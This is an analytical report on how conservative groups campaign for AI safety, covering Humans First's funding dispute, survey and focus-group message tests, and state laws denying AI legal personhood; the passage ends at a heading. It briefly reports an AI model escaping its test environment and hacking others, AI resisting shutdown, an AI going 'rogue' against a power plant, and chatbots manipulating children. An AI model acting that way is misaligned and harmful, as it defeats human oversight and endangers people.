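| Founders | Two CAIS employees incorporated the group, and CAIS staff looked for a conservative to lead half of it | CAIS still directs it |
| Start-up money | CAIS lent the group money, which Kremer says it has not repaid | Donors to CAIS are paying for the campaign |
| Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | A philanthropy he backs had given CAIS more than $10.5 million by early 2024 | He indirectly finances Humans First |
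| The left | Progressives helped run the group before April, and some organised protests in July | The conservative label is a disguise |
| Purpose | The group wants mandatory testing and approval of powerful AI models | The real aim is to censor what AI can say |

The evidence about the founders is solid and shows that Humans First did not begin as a spontaneous conservative revolt. Reuters called Kremer a co-founder, but others recruited her. The evidence about funding is less complete. Kremer would not tell Transformer how large the loan was, and the group did not answer when asked whether it had other funders. Some of Moskovitz's money may have reached the group through CAIS, but no published record shows a grant from him to Humans First. Transformer, which has published the most detailed history of the group, discloses that Moskovitz's philanthropy is its own main funder.

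The claims about who controls Humans First now and what it wants are much weaker. Progressives helped run the group when it openly called itself nonpartisan, so their presence then was no secret. Green Party members could join the protests because they were open to almost anyone. As for censorship, the signers of the May letter wanted AI tested for dangers such as bioweapons and hacking. A government could misuse an approval system to control what AI says, but Schachtel gives no evidence that Humans First wants that. Allen had also adopted the group's name and main idea before the time he says he began planning it with CAIS.

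Kremer says she had not heard of effective altruism until a few months before her interview with Transformer. She told the Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he had not given to CAIS for several years, and that the group was already independent when she joined. She said she joined because of stories of chatbots manipulating children and helping adults to kill themselves. "I'm not for sale," she said, and accused her critics of taking money from AI companies.

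She offered no proof of that accusation, but some of the critics have interests of their own. Transformer identifies Schachtel as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that Taylor Budowich, a former Trump White House official, founded the group, which campaigns for AI. Curtis's article, which accused the press of spreading a lie about Humans First, also promoted the Innovation Council. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* reports that David Sacks dismissed Humans First as "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language", the same words Schachtel used in The Dossier.

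### Whether the charge weakens the message

Amy Kremer's value to the campaign depends on her credentials, which gives her opponents something to attack. They can question those credentials by pointing to who lent her money, though that has no bearing on whether an AI model is safe. Opponents can't discredit a computer scientist by revealing their professional background, because it is already public.

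The change in April did not end the attacks and, according to Transformer, inflamed them. Free-market conservatives disliked Kremer's record as well as the group's origins. Nathan Leamer, who helps lead the advocacy arm of a political committee backed by AI investors, compared her to a man who stormed the Bastille. The May letter gave critics further material because its signers included Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, as The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reported. But Bannon and dozens of other Trump allies had also signed it, so the group's links to safety organisations had not led the right as a whole to shun it.

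There is little evidence about ordinary voters. In September 2026 several administration officials attacked effective altruism by name. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, observed that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the attacks began, and cited a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. One poll can't show a trend, and this one had no question about Humans First. Republican opposition to local data centres rose in the Annenberg surveys while conservative outlets were attacking Humans First. But the rise can't show what effect those attacks had, because most people who opposed a data centre may never have heard of either side.

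Finding out would take an experiment in which Republicans all got the same message from Kremer and a randomly chosen half were also told about the CAIS loan. Nobody appears to have done this, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. One reader who commented on Schachtel's article said that gun owners had learned to distrust the word "safety", and another said that Glenn Beck had fallen for a trap. A third reader of The Dossier still believed, based on local activity, that rural areas had a real grassroots conservative resistance. That reader thought the resistance was about water, power and land, and was "not opposed to AI per se".

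## A survey test of the Pope's words against those of AI's promoters

The Institute for Family Studies, the conservative research group where Michael Toscano works, compared Pope Leo's words with those of four other prominent men in a survey of almost 6,200 registered voters. Voters weren't told who wrote each message, so they couldn't reject it because of its author. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes the survey, which combined a national sample with larger samples in six states. Toscano and Stone class Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah as red (Republican) and Michigan as purple (closely contested).

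Voters read five quotations in random order, with no names attached. The order matters because someone who has just read a fierce attack on AI may judge the next quotation more harshly. The brief gives the share of voters who agreed with each quotation. The Washington Stand's *As AI ‘Nudify’ Apps Proliferate, Polls Show Strong Majority of U.S. Voters* (2026) adds how many disagreed with the quotations from Leo and Hawley. The neutral column shows everyone else.

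| Speaker | What voters read, in paraphrase | Agree | Disagree | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must make moral judgement a basic part of their work, so that their systems reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life | 60% | 8% | 32% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man's liberty and worth, helps to install a rich elite, and undermines America and its ideals | 44% | 18% | 38% |
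| Sam Altman | AI will greatly improve life by speeding up science and raising productivity | 38% | 18% | 44% |
| David Sacks | America must help its AI companies win by cutting red tape and becoming the easiest place to build | 35% | 21% | 44% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be the best thing civilisation has created, and people have a moral duty to develop it, not a reason to fear it | 32% | 31% | 37% |

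Voters rated each quotation separately, so the same person could agree with both Leo and Andreessen. The five shares add up to 209%, which means the average voter agreed with about two of the quotations.

Toscano and Stone break down other answers by party, including parents' worries and support for particular laws, but they report responses to the quotations only for voters as a whole. They give no results by religion. If about half the voters leaned Republican, the overall figures imply that at most about 16% of Republicans disagreed with Leo's words, a share that assumes everyone who disagreed was a Republican. Few conservatives can therefore have disagreed, but it is unclear how many agreed and how many were neutral.

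### Why the Pope's words came first

The tested words come from the Vatican's *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Builders AI Forum* (2025), which Leo sent to AI developers that November. In the full text, Leo says that God gave people the creative capacity behind AI and that the Church "therefore calls all builders of AI" to moral discernment. The words quoted in the brief leave out God and the Church. An atheist could accept "reverence for life", even though it may sound religious. So the survey shows that voters liked a moral request by a pope, but it did not test his religious reasons for making it.

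Leo also asks for very little here. He doesn't call for a law or tell any company to stop what it is doing. Most AI executives would say that they already exercise moral judgement, although Andreessen had mocked Leo's request online. The request's modesty probably explains why so few voters disagreed. It is more surprising that a third were neutral. Some may not have known what "moral discernment" meant, and others may have doubted that AI companies could be trusted to supervise themselves.

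Hawley makes a much stronger claim than Leo, that AI itself is harming workers and the country. Strong claims usually attract less agreement than mild ones, so Leo's 16-point lead doesn't show that a pope's moral language works better than a populist's. Hawley's words are arguably closer to the dignity framing than Leo's, because he mentions the working man's "worth". They may also have appealed to people worried about their jobs. In the same survey, 27% of voters were fairly or very worried that AI would take their job within two years, and voters without a college degree were more worried than graduates.

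The three quotations in favour of AI also differ in subject. Altman's is about science and productivity, and omits his statement in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity is close to building "digital superintelligence", which might have alarmed voters. Sacks's is about policy. Andreessen's combines several claims, and a voter who accepts a duty to develop AI might still disagree that it is the best thing civilisation has made. Toscano and Stone conclude from Andreessen's low score that Americans "do not feel morally obliged to advance AI", but the result can't show which claim put people off.

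Most voters were also suspicious of AI to begin with. When the institute asked how they saw AI, 36% chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". Almost any call for caution would probably have done better with them than almost any praise of AI, so how the five quotations ranked may mostly reflect what voters already thought.

None of the quotations uses technocratic risk language. Andreessen mentions risk only to dismiss it, and nobody cites a probability, a failed safety test or a warning from experts. So the survey can't show whether Leo's language moves voters more than a scientist's would.

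The survey came closest to testing talk of catastrophe when it asked whether AI companies should be liable for particular harms. It found that 70% of voters would hold a company liable if its AI system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% would if a system went "rogue" and shut down a power plant. Voters in the red states tended to be more supportive than the national average in both cases. A catastrophe described without any appeal to faith or family therefore drew about as much support for liability as a family tragedy. But most people want someone held responsible after a disaster, and they may be less interested in a warning about a possible one.

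In a later poll with YouGov, the Institute for Family Studies found that 82% of voters wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety and 4% were opposed. This fits the high support for plain safety demands in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

### What hiding the names can show

Hiding the names makes the survey a better test of language, as long as few voters recognised the quotations.

The survey did not show respondents the Pope's name, so it is a poorer guide to how people would react at a campaign event, where a speaker who quotes him will normally say so. Republicans might have answered much the same way if they had seen his name. But since the institute published its results in January, Leo has quarrelled with Trump and lost some favour among Catholic Republicans, so some Republicans would probably react against his name now.

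### The institute's interest in the result

The Institute for Family Studies was campaigning on AI policy when it published the survey. In *Mr. President, It’s Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025), it said it had "directly opposed" attempts in Congress to block state AI laws before a federal standard existed. On December 5, 2025, it joined 21 other groups in asking Trump not to sign an order penalising states that regulate AI. Their letter cited one of the institute's polls as evidence of public support. Trump signed an order later that month.

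The institute also has a financial link to the AI safety movement. *Institute for Family Studies* (2026), a grant notice the Future of Life Institute published in July, lists $550,000 for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI". The notice doesn't mention the survey, so it isn't evidence that the grant paid for it.

Toscano and Stone say they worded their questions as neutrally as possible, and report that several respondents accused them of favouring the AI industry. These complaints are weak evidence of balance, because people who write comments at the end of a survey often have strong opinions. Neutral questions also can't correct for the choice of quotations. Toscano and Stone chose a modest sentence from the Pope and a very grand one from Andreessen. If they had paired Leo's call to "disarm" AI, which he made a few months later, with a promise from Andreessen that every child would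 have a patient tutor, the gap might have been much smaller.

### The experiment on candidates

In a separate part of the survey, the institute tested whether a candidate's position on AI could affect votes. Each voter considered a Democratic or Republican candidate for the 2026 election in their district who supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. The institute assigned the party and policy at random. Voters then said whether the candidate's position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

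Trump and Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make companies liable for harms to children. Republicans differed by state on preemption. Toscano and Stone ranked the states by Trump's share of the 2024 vote and compared the top 17 with the rest. Trump voters in those 17 states reacted very negatively to Republican candidates who supported preemption, while Trump voters in the states where he did worst favoured such candidates. Toscano and Stone count conservatives who did not vote in 2024 as Trump voters. Their ranking puts Florida, which they elsewhere call a red state, in the middle group.

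The result for power plants was much weaker. Republicans nationally were close to neutral, and a candidate in a red state would lose very little support, if any, by backing faster permits. The title of the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* is too broad, because building power plants quickly is a central demand of accelerationists and these voters hardly objected to it. They objected most clearly to Washington stopping their states from regulating AI, which conservatives might dislike even if they had no strong opinion of the technology.

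There are also statistical reasons for caution. The full comparison covers three groups of states, two kinds of voter, two candidate parties and three positions, which makes 36 results. If respondents were spread evenly, each result would be based on about 170 people and have a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The red-state groups were probably larger because of the extra samples there. The authors say they extended the analysis to all the states after seeing a large difference between Republicans in their six chosen states and Republicans elsewhere. Patterns found this way often shrink in repeat studies. The authors also acknowledge that people's reports of how they would change their vote deserve some scepticism.

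The experiment's main limitation for studying framing is that it varied what candidates supported but not their reasons. A pastor might oppose preemption because parents should be able to protect their children through their own state's laws, and a safety researcher might oppose it because states should be free to require tests, but voters saw neither reason. The experiment can help a Republican decide which bill to support, but it can't help much in deciding how to argue for it.

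### A survey that would isolate the religious element

A better test would give each person one message, and the messages would differ only in the reason given. Each message could begin with "AI companies are trying to build machines smarter than any human" and end with "Congress should ban the release of such machines until independent inspectors approve them." One of these four sentences would go in between.

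| Message | The sentence that changes |
|---|---|
| Religious | "God made every person in his image, with a worth no machine can have, and no company may gamble with it." |
| Secular dignity | "Every person is equal to every other, with a worth no machine can have, and no company may gamble with it." |
| Human control | "People have a right to govern themselves, with the last word over any machine, and no company may take it away." |
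| Technocratic risk | "Experts put the chance of losing control of such machines at one in ten, and current tests cannot rule it out." |

All four sentences have 21 words, so none has the advantage of length. The first two differ only in their opening words, so a difference between their results would come from the appeal to God. The demand doesn't mention an off-switch because that would have put a human-control argument into every message. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and a real survey would need a figure that experts had given.

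Half the readers of each of the four messages would see it attributed to Pope Leo, and half would see no name, making eight groups. A ninth group would read no message. Leo has not called for this ban, so the researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that the attribution was false, or find another speaker willing to put their name to all four messages.

Everyone would then answer the same question about whether they support the ban. The survey should not ask whether they agree with the message, because a devout voter might agree with the sentence about God and still oppose the ban. The researchers should also record each person's religion and 2024 vote in a separate survey some weeks earlier, because a question about churchgoing just before the message could put people in a religious frame of mind.

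Suppose 50% of Republicans supported the ban after reading nothing. Suppose also that, without Leo's name, support was 53% after the risk message and 58% after either the secular dignity message or the religious one. The dignity message would have raised support more than the risk message, but mentioning God would have added nothing. If support after the religious message fell to 52% when it carried Leo's name, campaigners could use the argument but should leave out the Pope. The results might be quite different among Republicans who go to church every week, so the researchers would need to identify them.

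Such a test would need about 1,600 people per message, counting both those who saw Leo's name and those who did not, to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference between two messages. Four messages would take about 6,400 Republicans, slightly more than the number of voters of all parties in the institute's survey, and a no-message group of the same size would bring the total to 8,000. Testing whether Leo's name helps the religious message five points more than it helps the technocratic one would take about four times as many people per message. To get a separate result for white evangelicals, researchers would have to recruit them specially.

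## Focus groups and experiments on dignity and risk messages

Campaigners can seldom afford an experiment on 8,000 Republicans, so they usually test their wording with focus groups or a quick online survey. Several organisations have tested messages about AI this way, and psychologists have studied related questions for longer. Conservatives in these studies disliked some kinds of risk language and responded strongly to others. There is much less evidence about dignity and very little about faith.

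### Dial tests with conservatives and liberals

Engagious, an American message-testing firm, ran focus groups about AI with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. These were dial tests, in which participants listen to a script and turn a dial between 0 and 100 to show how much they agree with what they are hearing. Engagious' *Dial Testing Group vs. Focus Group* explains that the firm takes a reading from every dial once a second. The moderator writes down the group's average at the end of each sentence and can later ask people why the score rose or fell. The dials capture reactions before a talkative participant can influence the others, but people may score a sentence highly because they already believed it.

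Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that began with problems people could already see, such as lost jobs and harm to children. It then covered catastrophic risks and ended with six policies, including a "kill switch" and government testing of AI systems.

In July the script said that AI was making people dumber. Participants responded poorly because those who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber, though many worried about its effect on children. In August Engagious replaced the line with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better with both conservatives and liberals. This is encouraging for the use of dignity language with conservatives, but the new line did slightly better with liberals, so there is no sign that it appeals especially to the right.

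The old line was also a weak point of comparison because it insults anyone who uses ChatGPT, while the new one blames the machine. Neither line warns of catastrophe, so the comparison can't show whether messages about dignity work better than messages about risk. "Dehumanizing" is also vague, since it can describe both a tedious automated phone menu and an offence against the image of God.

The two rounds differed more sharply on catastrophic risk. In July, participants heard that they should take it seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, participants instead heard about a recent incident in which an AI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. According to Engagious, this had a "sizable persuasive effect", and participants no longer dismissed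 the future dangers as fearmongering.

Technocratic risk language usually combines a claim about danger with an appeal to authority. These conservatives seem to have objected mainly to the appeal to authority, since many accepted the danger once they heard about a real case. Amy Kremer's supporters have a similar reason to discount such warnings, because people who distrust technology billionaires are unlikely to be persuaded by hearing that the billionaires are worried. An independent scientist might have been more persuasive than the three executives, but the summary doesn't mention testing one.

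These results are weak evidence. Engagious changed several parts of the script at once. For example, the August version also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. The firm names no sponsor and doesn't give the scores or the number of participants. Focus groups are also small, so their average ratings can vary a good deal by chance. If 20 conservatives took part in each round and their ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, for example, chance alone could make the average differ by as much as 15 points between rounds.

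Participants supported the six policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, but they preferred particular rules to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men, probably only a handful, worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

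Engagious also tested a script in favour of AI. Participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children, a favourite prediction of Marc Andreessen's. So his more modest promises may not be much more popular than the grand claim that voters read in the Institute for Family Studies survey. However, Engagious itself considered the script's arguments weak, and a company with money at stake would probably have written a better one.

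### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

The Seismic Foundation, the group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, helped run a larger test on October 20 and 21, 2025. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report asking 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. This kept people from simply agreeing with every message.

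Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk had the lowest score overall. According to the paper's abstract, it came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

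None of the six themes was dignity or faith, so the test can't show where either would have ranked. Trump voters and the oldest respondents were the most receptive to messages about weapons of mass destruction. An AI model that helped someone make such a weapon could kill a great many people, so these voters were willing to listen to some warnings of catastrophe. They may find it easier to imagine an enemy with a weapon than a machine that nobody can stop. Trump's allies probably chose a good example when they warned him about bioweapons in the letter that Humans First organised.

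Rankings of this kind only compare messages with each other. A message about extinction could come last of 18 and still persuade people, and the message about jobs that came first might not change anyone's vote. With three messages per theme, the wording of one can also distort the theme's result. A message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real did badly enough to pull down the whole mental health theme. Without it, people would have picked mental health messages as the best and the worst about equally often.

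Trippenbach and colleagues think that worry about jobs is partly worry about dignity. Americans often told the foundation they feared for their work, even though unemployment was low, and people in its focus groups talked about respect and about being replaceable. This is close to John Paul II's view that work gets its dignity from the person doing it. If they are right, a campaigner could make the dignity argument to a trucker without using the word "dignity". But the focus groups also showed a difficulty with jobs as a political theme, because people rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

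The researchers argue that extinction messages failed partly because people avoid thinking about death. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death cling more tightly to their existing worldview. This support is shaky because *Many Labs 4* (2022), a large replication project, failed to find a standard effect that the theory predicts. A better explanation may be that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. That would also explain why the real incident worked in the Engagious groups.

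### Telling people that AI isn't conscious

Much of the language about dignity depends on a contrast between people and machines. Pope Leo wrote that AI does not feel joy or pain, and 83% of Americans agreed when YouGov showed them the statement without his name. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) suggests that this contrast could have an unwelcome effect for people who fear losing control of AI.

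FrameWorks is a nonprofit that studies how to explain social problems to the public. Its researchers gave people a definition of AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and told some of them that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In interviews and focus groups, participants who had argued that AI might one day take over seemed reassured when they heard this. They began to talk about AI as a technology people could control.

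The institute counted this result as a success because it considers it a misconception that AI is an existential threat, and wants people to think about biased data and unjust decisions instead. A safety campaigner would see the same result as a failure, since a system doesn't need feelings to resist being switched off. Anyone who quotes Leo on what machines lack should probably explain in the next sentence why such a machine could still be dangerous.

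The evidence is fairly thin. The FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement lists 100 short interviews, in two rounds of 50, and six focus groups of six people each. The institute also ran three survey experiments with 7,867 people between July 2022 and March 2023, but few Americans had used a chatbot then. People who now talk to one every day might be harder to convince that it is only a process for finding patterns.

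FrameWorks also criticises setting AI against humanity, arguing that this makes people forget the engineers, managers and officials who decide what AI does. The objection applies to some conservative rhetoric, especially Joe Allen's talk of "algorithmic immigrants". It applies less to Kremer, who names the billionaires she blames.

FrameWorks recommends appealing to the value of justice. In one of its experiments, 2,931 people each read one of 12 messages or none. Three messages appealed to fairness, rights or justice. The rights message was the closest to a dignity message because it began from the belief that all people have fundamental rights. But all three said that AI was harming "Black, Brown, and low-income communities", and the survey then asked whether biased AI harms minorities, so people who agreed may partly have been repeating what they had just read.

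This advice is aimed at the general public and would probably need changes for conservatives. Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, reports that the more conservative participants in the Clearer Thinking study were slightly less concerned about inequality and discrimination caused by AI, the only two of 16 possible harms on which political views made a noticeable difference. Many progressive organisers are still likely to follow the advice, because the FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) turns the institute's research into a toolkit for advocates. A coalition that wants both progressives and conservatives may end up using two vocabularies, as Humans First did before it split.

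### Appeals to purity and loyalty

The idea of fitting an argument to conservative values comes from research on subjects other than AI. According to moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop, liberals judge right and wrong mostly by care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. If so, many liberal causes may do badly with conservatives because liberals argue for them mostly in terms of care and fairness.

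Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested two environmental messages in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013). Some participants read about the harm people were doing to nature, while others read about contamination and the need to purify the environment, with pictures of filthy air and water. The purity message largely removed the difference between liberals' and conservatives' views on the environment. Feinberg and Willer later found that conservatives were more open to universal health insurance when they read that it would mean fewer infected people than when they read that everyone deserves to be healthy.

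These results encouraged many campaigners, but the first attempt to use the method on AI failed. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, began by showing that conservatives were warier of AI than liberals were. In a survey of 400 people, the more conservative participants were, the less comfortable they felt relying on AI to diagnose disease or drive a car. A second study of 417 people covered 27 tasks and found this difference only for tasks with serious consequences, not for ones such as recommending music.

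The differences were small, and Castelo and Ward could trace most of them to conservatives seeing more risk in these uses of AI. This is only a correlation, since the study did not change how risky AI seemed to anyone. But it fits badly with the idea that talking about risk does not sway conservatives, because seeing risk seems to have made them wary.

They then tried to make conservatives more favourable to AI in health care. In one experiment, people read either a purity argument, that AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, or a fairness argument, that it would give more people access to good care. Another experiment included only conservatives, and its conservative argument appealed to tradition and loyalty as well as purity. It described innovation as the American way and the health of all Americans as a patriotic duty. The table gives average support for AI in health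 care, where a higher number means more support.

| Experiment | Participants | After the conservative argument | After the liberal argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity against fairness | Conservatives | 6.76 | 6.51 |
| Purity against fairness | Liberals | 7.07 | 7.90 |
| Purity, tradition and loyalty against fairness and care | Conservatives | 6.23 | 6.26 |

The choice of argument made no clear difference to conservatives in either experiment. In the first, the purity argument did noticeably worse with liberals than the fairness argument, so a message tailored to one side's moral values may put off the other side without persuading its intended audience. Only 54 conservatives took part in that experiment and 188 in the second. With samples of this size, a large advantage for the conservative argument is unlikely, but a small one could easily have gone undetected. Neither experiment included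 a group that read no argument, so both arguments may have persuaded conservatives equally well or not at all.

Miller, Kremer and the others want the opposite result, which is to make conservatives more wary of AI. They may have an easier task. Castelo and Ward's patriotic argument didn't address the worry that an AI doctor might make a fatal mistake, whereas a campaigner's appeal to purity or loyalty would fit a worry the listener already has. But a listener who is already worried may not need persuading.

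Castelo and Ward suggested that their arguments might have worked better coming from a conservative the audience trusted. They also couldn't rule out that conservatives disliked AI companies, which many on the right considered liberal, rather than the technology itself. Humans First relies on both possibilities by having Kremer as its chair and targeting technology billionaires.

The political pattern has also changed since 2021. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures. Conservatives' concern barely moved, from 45% to 44%, during three years of increasingly prominent warnings. These figures can't show why. Conservatives may have found the warnings unconvincing, as they did in the July dial tests, or Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have kept their concern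 from rising.

None of these researchers randomly assigned some conservatives to read a dignity or religious argument and others to read a technocratic argument for the same demand. Engagious compared scripts from different weeks, and Toscano and Stone included no technocratic message among their anonymous quotations. The main claim behind the religious and dignity campaigns is that their language moves conservatives more than talk of risk does. That is still a reasonable guess, but it has no direct test to support it.

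### Religious belief and attitudes to AI

Churchgoers worry about what AI will do to Christianity, but the wider studies have found only weak links between faith and concern about AI. A strong link would at least have suggested that religious arguments have a natural audience.

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) report the largest of these studies in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*. In May 2024 they asked 1,330 American adults how concerned they were about eight possible developments, including a robot that recommends cancer treatment and robots "that look like cute furry kittens" teaching children to read. Concern rose with religiosity, with a gap of about half a point on a seven-point scale between the least and the most religious, after allowing for sex, party, education and other differences. But more religious people were no less supportive of developing AI further, and no more likely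 to think that its risks outweigh its benefits.

Palm and colleagues may have understated the influence of religion because they adjusted for trust in science and for the belief that scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI. If faith makes some people more cautious about science, and that makes them more cautious about AI, the adjustment would hide part of religion's effect. They found that party made no difference to concern about AI.

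Earlier studies had mixed results. Palm and colleagues cite a survey of Polish students in which strong believers seemed more prone to fear AI. They also cite experiments by Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright (2023), who found that thinking about God made people more willing to accept an AI system's recommendations. Karataş and Cutright argued that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they see less reason to prefer a human adviser.

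This finding is awkward for anyone who wants to use religious language against AI. The Christian teaching that people are made in God's image could support the demand that humans stay in charge, but the teaching that they are also fallible and sinful could make a machine's judgement look better by comparison. The finding may also help explain why religious young voters in the Heartland survey were more willing than atheists to let AI make policy. However, accepting a recommendation is a much smaller step than giving up control, and Karataş and Cutright's participants did not read an argument about AI and human dignity.

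Being spiritual may matter more than being religious. In the Clearer Thinking study, Travis M. found that people who described themselves as spiritual worried more than others about autonomous weapons that choose their own targets. This was the clearest link with spirituality, and although the correlation was modest (0.25), it was unlikely to be due to chance, even in a study that checked many combinations. Leo and JD Vance both say that humans must make decisions to kill, so a moral appeal on this subject might find listeners in both parties.

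*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults about AI systems that could perceive the world and feel pleasure or pain. Among respondents, 31% agreed that governments should ban such systems and 41% disagreed. More supported restraint by companies, with 41% agreeing that developers should never choose to build such systems and 31% disagreeing. Each person saw only half of the statements on policy and risk, so about 400 people answered each question. These figures are for the public as a whole. Religious believers may well differ, since a machine with an inner life would challenge what many of them think is special about human beings.

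In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the typical respondent put the chance that AI already had experiences of this kind at 5%, and the chance that it would have them by 2100 at 60%. 59% thought that AI systems with feelings would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed. This is consistent with the FrameWorks interviews, in which people grew calmer on hearing that AI was not conscious. Leo's claim that machines feel nothing is therefore easy for Americans to accept about current AI, but many expect it to stop being true.

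## Dignity and human control in Republican bills and state laws

Republican legislators have proposed many limits on AI since 2022, and some have defended them by appealing to God, human uniqueness or the need to keep people in charge. They have had the most success with laws that deny machines legal rights or protect children from chatbots. Their bills to control the most powerful systems have been much less successful.

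### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in law. Companies are legal persons, so they can own land, sign contracts and be sued. No American court has recognised an AI system as a legal person. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where legislators have introduced bills that would bar such recognition or declare that AI cannot be conscious.

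*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) gives the history of the early laws. FastDemocracy tracks the Tennessee bill in *HB 849*, Legilist tracks the Oklahoma bill in *HB 3546* (2026), and the Ohio House of Representatives lists the Ohio hearings in *Technology and Innovation*.

| State | What the measure provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho (2022) | AI, nature, nonhuman animals and objects may not have personhood | Law |
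| North Dakota (2023) | A general definition of "person" for reading state law, which replaced an outright ban in the first draft | Law |
| Utah (2024) | No court, agency or legislature may recognise legal personhood in AI or ten other categories, including weather | Law |
| Tennessee (2026) | "Person" in state law does not include AI, software, hardware or any machine | Law, after votes of 93–2 and 26–6 |
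| Oklahoma (2026) | AI and other nonhuman objects may not have personhood | Passed the House but did not become law |
| Ohio (2025) | AI is "nonsentient" and may not be a person, spouse, company officer or owner of property | Three committee hearings, with no vote recorded |

The early laws had little to do with AI. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's law, told a Senate committee that farming businesses had raised the issue with her because they feared animals would gain legal rights. She also warned of a Texas brothel staffed by robots with workers' rights. When a colleague asked whether anyone in Idaho was seeking personhood for nonhumans, she said no and called her bill "proactive". James Patrick, a state senator, said "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count" when explaining his support for the bill.

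Walt Brooks, who sponsored the Utah bill, was mainly worried about environmentalists who wanted legal rights for rivers and lakes. He said of his bill, "It identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it." One supporter told senators that people should see themselves as stewards of nature, not its equals, which is close to the doctrine of dominion. Liebman argues that the sponsors' religious outlook shaped both laws, and notes that Brooks once named the Bible in a candidate questionnaire as the book that best explains his political philosophy. But that answer is weak evidence of why he sponsored the bill, and he gave a different reason at the hearings.

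North Dakota's bill came closer to the human-control argument. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traced the bill to fears that digital systems would replace human government.

Newer bills are aimed at AI itself, and some of their sponsors do appeal to God. In Ohio, Thaddeus Claggett based his bill on the image of God. Evans (2025), in *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*, quotes him saying that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human", probably an allusion to Balaam's donkey in the Book of Numbers. Claggett concluded from this that a machine cannot answer for what it does, so "the human is responsible before the court".

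In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), Senator Mark Pody also said that Tennessee's bill would protect human dignity and separate machines from "God-created life". His co-sponsor, Michele Reneau, spoke of inalienable rights and of people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots. The bill as filed would also have stated that AI is not "life", but FastDemocracy's summary of the enacted law mentions only "person".

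Cody Maynard of Oklahoma made the same case without religion. He said AI is a man-made tool and "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He also wanted to stop anyone from using AI to avoid accountability. His bill passed the House 94 to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), so it did not need religious language to succeed there.

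Democrats have also been more willing to support bills that deal only with AI. They cast 34 of the 39 votes against the Idaho and Utah laws, which covered animals and nature as well as AI. Republicans hold 75 seats in Tennessee's House and 81 in Oklahoma's, so at least a dozen Democrats in each chamber must have voted for the bill.

The law review article *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that the states denying personhood to AI have also declared embryos to be persons. It asks how legislators can justify treating the two differently, since both might develop the abilities of an adult human. One answer is the dignity framing, in which worth comes from being human and never from ability, so an embryo has it before it can think and a machine lacks it however well it reasons. This suggests that some legislators hold a consistent view of the human person, although states with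 conservative majorities would probably pass both kinds of law even without one.

### What the bans would do about control

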